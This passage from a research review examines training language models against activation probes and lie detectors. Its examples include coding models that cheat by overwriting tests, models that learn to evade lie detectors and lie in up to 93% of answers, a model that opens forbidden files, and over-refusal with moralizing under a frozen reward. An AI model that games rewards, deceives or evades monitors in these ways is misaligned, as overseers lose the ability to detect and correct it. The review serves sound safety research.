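- Include easier problems.

The preference for screening goes against the first experiments, in which penalties did better. Screening with probes avoided the change in activations, but some of the screened runs still cheated.

Applying most of this advice in medical chat reduced sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of training without the flaw, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. However, the probe was weak. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 75% of the sycophantic answers in a validation set and 48% of the non-sycophantic ones, so training excluded about half of the acceptable answers. The published ablations do not include dropping answers at random, which would show how much the probe contributed.

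On biographies, the improved probe set-up reduced cheating by 9 points, compared with 86 for an improved judge. The probe caught 68% of fabricated biographies in validation but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

The paper's 670 training runs took roughly 8 to 12 GPU-hours each, or about 5,400 to 8,000 GPU-hours in total. At the first project's price of around $3.40 per GPU-hour, they would cost between $18,000 and $28,000. Running ten seeds is affordable for a 4-billion-parameter model but would be expensive for a large one.

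### Making the penalty larger than the reward

*hacktrace* gives more evidence on the size of the penalty. It trains Qwen3-8B on programming contest problems with a prompt that permits shortcuts, such as writing the expected outputs into the code. The reward is 1 if the visible tests pass, minus $\lambda$ times the probe's score, which lies between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing solutions were cheats.

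| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Cheats among passing solutions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 2% to 3% |
| 10 | 1% to 5% |

At $\lambda = 1$, which corresponds to the penalty of 3 on LeetCode, a cheat that the probe detects with certainty gets a reward of 0, the same as an honest failure. At $\lambda = 2$ it gets −1, so failing honestly is better. The comparison is imperfect because the two weaker penalties were tested only on a mixture that included problems with wrong tests, which no honest solution can pass. With longer training, cheating at $\lambda = 1$ also fell to zero.

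Strong penalties raised the share of attempts that passed honestly from 5–8% to 27–32%. Many of those solutions were still wrong, since only 16–19% of attempts were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests.

The probe's training labels mattered too. The researchers labeled all attempted shortcuts as cheating, even those that failed. When they trained detectors only on successful cheats in a version with editable tests, most detectors gave attempted shortcuts lower cheating scores than honest work. Perfect screening on LeetCode had a related weakness because its labels left out overwriting that did not count as a successful cheat.

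### Advantage Modification

A probe usually needs labeled examples of cheating. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, avoid the need for labeled cheating by building a detector from 80 pairs of ordinary sentences they wrote about subjects other than coding. In one pair, one sentence describes a worker who closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the other describes a worker who fixes the underlying problem. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction $d$.

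Their method, Advantage Modification, projects each rollout's activations onto this direction and compares the result with the rest of the GRPO group:

$$s_i = h_i\cdot d, \qquad z_i = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\,0.1)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation vector, and $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The better of the two versions changes the reward of every rollout with $z_i > 0$ to

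$$r_i' = r_i\big(1-\alpha\,\text{sigmoid}(z_i)\big)$$

and leaves the others alone. GRPO then computes advantages from the new rewards. The other version subtracts $\alpha z_i$ from the reward instead.

The paper describes $h_i$ as coming from the last token of the prompt. All rollouts in a group share a prompt, so they would then get the same score and the method would have no effect. The activations presumably come from the response.

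Suppose a cheat has a reward of 3.5 and $z = 1$, for which the sigmoid is 0.73. With $\alpha = 1$, its reward falls to 0.94, which is still more than the reward of 0.5 for an honest failure. With $\alpha = 2$, it falls to −1.6. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, cheated 84% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ but only 24.9% of the time with $\alpha = 2$.

| Training with the loophole | Phi-4-mini, cheating | Phi-4-mini, problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B, cheating | Llama-3.2-3B, problems solved |
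|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, subtracting | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplying | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplying version did best on both models, cutting cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B. These are large reductions for a detector trained without coding examples, but they leave much more cheating than the strong penalties in *hacktrace* do. Wu and Tang did not compare their method with a trained probe.

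One limitation is that the penalty depends on how a rollout's probe score compares with its group's average. With $\alpha = 2$, any rollout even slightly above the average loses its whole reward or more. If all 16 rollouts cheat, those below the average therefore keep their full 3.5 points, and if none cheats, correct solutions above the average still lose theirs. In training without the loophole, the penalty lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the false alarms were largely unrelated to whether a solution was correct.

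Wu and Tang also found that cheating depends on how often honest attempts earn reward. Their models first tried to overwrite the tests, failed, went back to solving problems, and then returned to cheating with more success. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, cheating returned sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating.

### Evasion or ordinary drift

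A probe may become less reliable as the model changes. In the first LeetCode experiments, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of runs where the model learned to cheat, but barely changed in the other runs. Wong and colleagues saw this as a possible sign that the model was learning to evade its monitors, but they had too few runs to be sure.

A monitor's overall accuracy can fall during training even if its error rates on honest rollouts and on cheats stay the same. Suppose it always flags 5% of honest rollouts and catches 75% of cheats. At the start, when no rollouts are cheats, it is 95% accurate. Once 80% of rollouts are cheats, its accuracy is $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 79\%$, 16 points lower. A drop in overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that the cheats themselves have changed.

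A better test is to run the same text through the original and trained models and compare the probe's readings. This matters because most of these probes read the model being trained, whereas RLFR's read a frozen copy. *hacktrace* uses activations that the current model computes as it writes, and the ten-seed LeetCode study also reads the current model. The first LeetCode probe was trained on the original model's activations and apparently applied to those of the current model. Wu and Tang also take their direction from the original model and seem to apply it to the current one.

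In the ten-seed study, models trained with a probe penalty first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. The probe's readings on fixed text fell only after cheating had become common, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was largest at the layer the probe read.

The paper calls this evasion and concludes that a plain penalty is enough to cause it. But GRPO's gradient has no activation term, so the change has to be a side effect of making some texts more likely. The change could still be systematic if the internal state that leads to low-scoring text is also the state the probe reads.

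The competing explanation is that training on successful cheats makes a model treat cheating as normal, so a deception probe gives cheating a lower score. Further tests on the same benchmark support this. On a fixed set of cheats, the probe's score fell by 0.17 in a model trained without a probe and by 0.25 in one trained with the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning on the penalty-trained model's responses, with no reward, lowered the score by 0.27. The models also became more willing to endorse overriding a test when asked directly.

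Ordinary drift therefore seems to account for much of the change, but not all of it. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the readings fell steadily even though the model never learned to cheat. The probe flagged about 60% of the honest rollouts at first and almost none by the end. On a separate set of real cheats, the share it caught dropped from 89% to 48%. The model had no successful cheats to learn from, so the penalties for false alarms are the likelier cause. This failure is worrying because the model's behavior looks fine throughout.

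Wu and Tang found that their shortcut direction hardly rotated during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the original and trained models. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because cheats can move along a direction that stays the same, and the models they checked had not trained against the score. *hacktrace* has more relevant evidence because it tested a probe after training with a strong penalty. On the larger Qwen3-14B, the probe still separated cheats from honest work with an AUC of 0.993, but it had learned from the same kinds of cheat, and the run lasted only 120 steps.

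### When a simple check is enough

All these cheats leave traces in the code. On LeetCode, a text search could find any response that defines its own test function, and preventing the model from replacing the tests would be even simpler. Wu and Tang acknowledge this and present their set-up as a way to study cheating, not as a realistic use of the method.

A small experiment from July 2026 trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic. A bug in the grader made it accept a particular wrong answer, which the prompt included as a hint, and the model soon learned to copy it. A probe on the model's activations detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the response with the hint detected every case. When the grader also required written steps, a disguised version of the cheat never became common, and the model learned to do the arithmetic.

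Simple checks can also work as penalties, though some stay accurate during training much better than others. In *hacktrace*, a classifier using 22 features of the finished code and tests distinguished cheats from honest work with an AUC of 0.985. The best probe that used only the activations from writing the code reached 0.987. As a penalty, the 22-feature classifier held cheating to 1.2% and was still accurate after 240 steps. When a classifier based on word frequencies was the penalty, its AUC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and by the end 46% of passing solutions in training were cheats again. The probe, which was not used during that run, still flagged 96% of these cheats.

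## Lie detectors in training and the dispute over using them

A text search can find code that replaces its own tests, but it can't detect whether an ordinary answer is a lie. A probe for deception would therefore be especially valuable, and hard to replace if models learned to evade it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe only to select which answers in a dataset got a closer check before labelers compared them, not to score the model's outputs during training. Models trained on those labels lied in 8% to 93% of their answers, depending on the settings.

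### How the detector affects the labels

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 synthetic conversations. Each has a system prompt that states several facts, a user's question, a truthful answer, and a deceptive answer. In one example, the assistant runs inside an app that recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions a rise in usage. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the facts in the conversation.

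The training method, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector), assumes that careful labelers recognize lies but are expensive, while cheap labelers miss them and prefer the deceptive answer. It has four steps:

1. Careful labelers mark 5% of the examples as truthful or deceptive.
2. The trainer fits a linear probe to these examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of each answer.
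3. The probe checks the remaining answers. Careful labelers review the ones it flags, and cheap labelers judge the rest.
4. The model trains on the resulting preferences, with either DPO or GRPO. GRPO needs a score for every new answer, so the trainer first fits a reward model to the preferences.

A formula simulated the choices of both kinds of labeler. It gives a truthful answer 1 point, a lie that the probe catches −1, and a lie that the probe misses 2. The larger the difference in points between two answers, the more likely the labeler is to choose the higher-scoring one. The labeler chooses a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time. It chooses a caught lie over the truth 12% of the time according to the formula, although the paper reports 5%.

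The method saves reviews mainly when lies are rare. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Careful labelers would have to read about 3,000 answers to find 300 lies, enough to train a probe that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. The probe would then flag 15,000 answers for review, bringing the total to 18,000 reviews. Reviewing 18,000 random answers instead would catch only 15% of the lies.

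### The detection rate at which lying stops paying

Let $t$ be the share of lies that the probe catches. If a model's lies are no harder to catch than those in the dataset, the average rewards are

$$\text{lying: } (1-t)\times 2 + t\times(-1) = 2-3t, \qquad \text{telling the truth: } 1$$

Lying stops being the better choice when the detection rate $t$ reaches one third, where $2 - 3t = 1$. With random reviews that catch 15% of lies, lying earns 1.55 and is still the better choice. With a probe that catches 80%, it earns −0.4.

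The experiments show how badly this calculation can mislead. Cundy and Gleave evaluated three of the trained models in detail, on 100 prompts each:

| Training method | Lies caught in the training data | Average reward for lying, by the formula | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

For comparison, the original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers, often because the system prompt described an assistant that outsiders had forced to lie.

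The first model lied even though the formula predicted that it would be honest. The formula assumes that a lying model can't choose which lies to tell, but GRPO gave the model a way to learn to choose. If the detector would catch only 5% of the lies the model has learned to write, the average reward for lying is 1.85. The formula therefore needs the detection rate on the trained model's own lies, which nobody can measure before training.

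### What pushed the models toward honesty or evasion

With GRPO, models switched abruptly from honesty to lying in more than 85% of their answers once the detection rate fell below a turning point. The paper gives different values for that point, ranging from 60% to 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

A higher detection rate helps partly because it leaves the reward model fewer missed lies to learn from. The preference training data contains 58,500 lies, so a probe that catches 57% misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900. Cundy and Gleave also tried a second reward model that learned from each answer's exact score instead of from preferences. It recognized 55% of missed lies at a detection rate of 70%, but only 35% at a detection rate of 88%. Over the same range, the trained models' lying fell from about 90%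 to 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone explains such a large drop. Another likely factor is that GRPO keeps pushing toward whichever answer scores higher, so a small change in the scores can reverse the outcome.

The second reward model also required a higher detection rate before the trained models became honest. It reproduces even the probe's mistakes more accurately because it is a more accurate reward model, which is normally an improvement.

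Raising the detection rate can be easy. When Cundy and Gleave allowed the probe to flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1%, it caught about 91% of lies instead of 68%. In SOLiD, a false alarm leads to only one extra review. Cundy and Gleave also tried skipping the review and giving every flagged answer a low score. This would save 48,600 reviews in a typical set-up, but a false alarm then lowers the score of a truthful answer, which gives the reward model information about the probe's quirks. In preliminary tests of this variant, lying became more common again at detection rates above 90%.

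The KL penalty matters because the reference model rarely lies. The trainer maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from that model. If the reward model were perfect, replacing a truthful answer with a lie the detector misses would gain 1 point. The penalty outweighs that gain if writing such lies raises the KL divergence by more than $1/\beta$. At the default $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 10. At that limit, the trained model's answers are typically about $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as they were under the reference model. At $\beta = 0.001$, the limit is 1,000, which hardly constrains answers of at most 103 tokens.

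The results are consistent with this explanation. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong KL penalty brought lying close to zero, but when the penalty's weight $\beta$ was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. At the weakest penalty, these answers all followed one template of vague, cautious phrases. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. A KL penalty protects honesty only if the reference model is honest, because it would preserve that model's habit of lying just as well.

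Cundy and Gleave think DPO led to less lying because it doesn't give the model feedback on its own answers, whereas GRPO scores eight of them per prompt. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the GRPO runs also used a separate reward model and a small bonus for varied output, and the DPO runs included an extra term that trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. At a detection rate of about 90%, lying stayed below 10% in the DPO runs even with a very weak KL penalty.

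Some of the measured lies are debatable. GPT-4o labeled whether answers were deceptive, and its labels matched people's 91% of the time. In one conversation, the assistant had information that a museum exhibit about a company's environmental record was fabricated. An answer from a GRPO-trained model stated that nobody had audited the record but still presented it as the company's stated goals. Cundy and Gleave label this a partial truth, which is better than a flat denial but would still mislead a reader.

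### The case against training on a detector

The argument against this kind of training predates the experiments. *AGI Ruin* is a 2022 list of dangers that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it he writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." His reasoning is that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect.

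In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turns this into a rule. A developer can train on a model's final output, but must never train on the method that produced it or on the tools used to analyze that method. People use those tools to detect misbehavior, and training on them would make them fail when people need them most.

Mowshowitz was responding to experiments at OpenAI. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that penalizing "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehavior and led the models to hide their intent. This is strong evidence about written reasoning but weaker evidence about activations. A model can leave a plan out of its written reasoning and still act on it, whereas changing the activations that a probe reads may also change the behavior.

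*AGI Ruin* says that training against a detector works "partially" but doesn't say how much of each effect to expect. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that this varies widely. The same probe produced a mostly honest model at one threshold and a mostly dishonest one at another. But their largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, and Yudkowsky is concerned with systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Such a system might find evasions that never appear in a small model's samples.

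*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* makes a similar argument from natural selection. Suppose each round of ordinary training creates ten bad habits and a detector removes nine of them. After 20 rounds, the model has 20 bad habits that the detector misses. A detector that once caught 90% of bad habits would now give a false sense of security. The essay would still allow such training if developers evaluate the version of the model from before the training and make it just as widely available. They would then trust the new version no more than the old one. This precaution is sensible, but it can't reveal problems that depend on abilities the model gained later.

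The best argument against a complete ban is that training on outputs alone can also go badly wrong. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on a version of Countdown in which the model was told not to open a file containing the target number. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When a score from the model's activations lowered the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

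The benefit carried over to a chess task that the models had not trained on. In 30% of attempts, the original model opened a forbidden file containing the best move. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it did so 99% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for models trained with the activation score.

A ban also needs a definition of "interpretability tool". Developers have trained on reward models for years, and a typical reward model is much like a probe on its own final activations. A defender of the ban could answer that reward models read a separate network, so their failure doesn't make it harder to see what happens inside the trained model. That answer narrows the ban, which would then allow training on probes that read a frozen copy of the model.

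### Making the intended behavior easier to learn

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simple ways of training against a probe fail, but disputes that every method must fail. Suppose a model trains on correct mathematics written in pirate slang. If the trainer deletes the "pirate" direction from each gradient, the data still rewards pirate slang, so the model will learn it by another route. Goodfire calls this fighting backpropagation. It wants methods for choosing what the model learns from each example that leave no pressure to find another route.

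For reinforcement learning, this means making the reward easier to get through the intended behavior than through evasion. Goodfire's main example is RLFR, which rewarded Gemma for correcting or retracting false claims. The forbidden-file experiment also fits, because an honest model could solve the puzzles without the file. The prompt gave an interval that contained the target number, and the model could learn that the target was always the lowest number in it. Yeung and Ramaswamy's small model had no comparably easy honest route.

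Critics reply in *goodfire and training on interpretability* that choosing what a model learns works only if people can identify and correctly interpret everything in the gradient. Otherwise, the training pressure moves into the parts they missed.

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire provide some evidence for this objection. They trained a small network to predict a label and repeatedly removed the directions that revealed an unwanted feature. When they updated the removal at least every ten steps, a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the feature. Yet the network was 80% accurate, when the best possible accuracy without the feature was 65%. It had combined the unwanted feature with permitted ones in a nonlinear code, which a nonlinear probe could still read almost perfectly.

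This experiment removed information from the network directly, which is harsher than subtracting a probe's score from a reward. It still suggests that frequently updating a probe to keep up with a changing model can make the information harder for simple probes to read.

### Whether withholding the gradient protects the detector

Many defenses of training on probes rely on blocking gradients through them. Fel and colleagues tested this approach in the forbidden-file task and in training that discouraged harmful answers. They measured how well the original probe worked before and after training, then fitted a new one.

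| | Forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | Harmful answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original probe, after training with a gradient through it | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Original probe, after training on scores alone | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| New linear probe, after training with a gradient | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Withholding the gradient helped keep the original probe accurate. The new probes show that training with the gradient moved the information without erasing it. The results on harmful answers come from one run per setting, after only 50 updates. When the run with the gradient continued to 400 updates on one model, the original probe's AUC fell to 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not.

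A probe can keep working on familiar text while the model learns to write text that the probe misjudges. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, no gradient passed through the lie detector, which read the original model's activations and ran only before preference training began. The GRPO models still learned to evade the detector, because the reward model had learned which kinds of lies it missed.

Something similar happened when Fel and colleagues took the whole reward from a frozen copy of the original model. The harmfulness of the answers fell from 0.70 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With much longer training, the answers became repeated refusals or long moralizing passages. These were useless but scored well, even though the frozen copy was undamaged.

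Unlike training with a gradient through the probe, training without one has to sample an evasion to find it. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs used 150,000 sampled answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie that the reward model scores highly, a run would contain about 150 of them even before GRPO made them more common. If the rate is one in 10 million, a run would have a 1.5% chance of containing any.

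Withholding the detector's gradient makes the search for evasions slower and noisier, but an undetected lie still gets the same reward. The protection is weakest when evasions are already common, when a run is long, or when intermediate steps toward an evasion also get some reward. In a 2025 stress test, Gupta and Jenner found that reinforcement learning defeated some probes but not others, even without gradients through the probe.

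### Research first, or training under conditions

Some researchers oppose using these methods in frontier models for now but want experiments to continue. Their main argument is that every training signal, including human ratings of finished answers, is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. A signal from activations might be better or worse than the others, and only experiments can show which. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* similarly argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment, and that some are more useful in training while others are better kept out of it.

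Fel and colleagues also call for more research and say it is an open question whether their mostly favorable results will hold for frontier models. The forbidden-file experiment used a model with 9 billion parameters, and they trained no model larger than 32 billion.

A serious objection is that developers may not be able to learn from failures they can't see. If a lie detector stops flagging answers, the model may have stopped lying or the detector may have stopped working. In small experiments, researchers can tell which happened because they know which answers are lies, as they do in DolusChat. Such experiments are therefore worth doing, but they don't solve the problem for a frontier model, where nobody has a complete list of the lies. Research could also encourage companies to adopt a method before anyone understands how it fails.

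One defense of training on internal signals draws an analogy to human compassion. A commenter on *goodfire and training on interpretability* notes that people feel good or bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy or suffering. The brain's reward system therefore seems to respond to something inside a person's model of the world, much as a probe reward responds to activations. Compassion is also fairly robust and doesn't disappear with age.

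This might work in people because they learn beliefs and desires in different ways. A reward can change what a person wants, while beliefs mostly change when predictions turn out to be wrong. So the reward can't directly make the belief "my friend is suffering" less accurate. An AI could have the same protection if its reward updated the part that chooses actions but not the part that the interpretability tool reads.

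Current language models don't separate predictions from choices in this way, since the same parameters produce both. Running the probe on a frozen copy, as in RLFR, separates them partially. Even with complete separation, rewards could have an indirect effect. People sometimes avoid news about suffering because it is unpleasant, which leaves their beliefs less complete even though no reward has altered them directly. Similarly, an AI that tried a deceptive plan the detector happened to miss would get a reward and become more likely to repeat it. The defense therefore supports research on systems designed with this separation, but offers little reassurance about adding a probe reward to an ordinary language model.

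### Detectors kept out of training

Developers can also keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to accept a finished model. Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring for anyone who trains with a lie detector. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a simple example to show why holding a detector out of training could be valuable.

Suppose only 10% of a developer's training recipes produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer tries recipes at random and keeps the first model that passes, the probability that it is aligned is

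$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.1} = 50\%$$

Now suppose the developer trains each model to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to do so. Almost every model will pass, so passing provides no information and the probability remains about 10%.

The advantage comes from throwing away failed models instead of repairing them. This is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer would need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes.

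Several things weaken the safeguard:

- **Few good models, or a weak test.** If 1% of recipes work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.
- **Recipes that succeed or fail together.** Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the recipes work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model fails the test and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the probability is back to 10%.
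- **Learning from failures.** Developers rarely pick the next recipe at random. If they change it in response to what the detector found, they are slowly optimizing against the detector by hand. This usually causes much less overfitting than gradient descent does, but the risk grows with every attempt.
- **Detectors with the same blind spots.** If two tests like the one above make independent errors, a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. If they always make the same errors, the second test adds nothing and the probability stays at 50%.

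Shared blind spots are a particular problem for probes. When Fel and colleagues trained through a probe at layer 19, the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onward, so a probe held in reserve at layer 15 would also have lost some accuracy. Newly fitted probes worked well in these experiments, but fitting one takes labeled examples of the behavior, and developers won't have those for a kind of deception they haven't noticed.

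Goodfire proposes using some interpretability methods for training and different ones for testing. Training methods have to be fast because they run constantly, but a test before release can take much longer and could use automated agents that investigate the model in many ways. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful methods so far rely on similar assumptions about how networks represent information, which limits how independent the two sets can be. Researchers could measure that independence by training a model against one detector and checking how much worse the others get at catching the misbehavior that remains.

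Cundy and Gleave found an encouraging sign that evasion may be incomplete. Most answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored far higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also raised more false alarms. In the coding experiments, too, some probes still worked after training while others got much worse. A held-out detector therefore needs to be tested on the trained model as well as the original.

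Such tests need models that lie the way a future model might. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models trained to lie often admit it when asked, so asking them works extremely well as a lie detector. A detector's success on these models is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a model that hides its lies. Researchers can train a model to hide a false belief more carefully, but then they can't easily confirm that it has the belief. One partial solution is to choose beliefs that affect other behavior. For example, a belief about the user's gender can influence a model's answers even if the model never reveals it.
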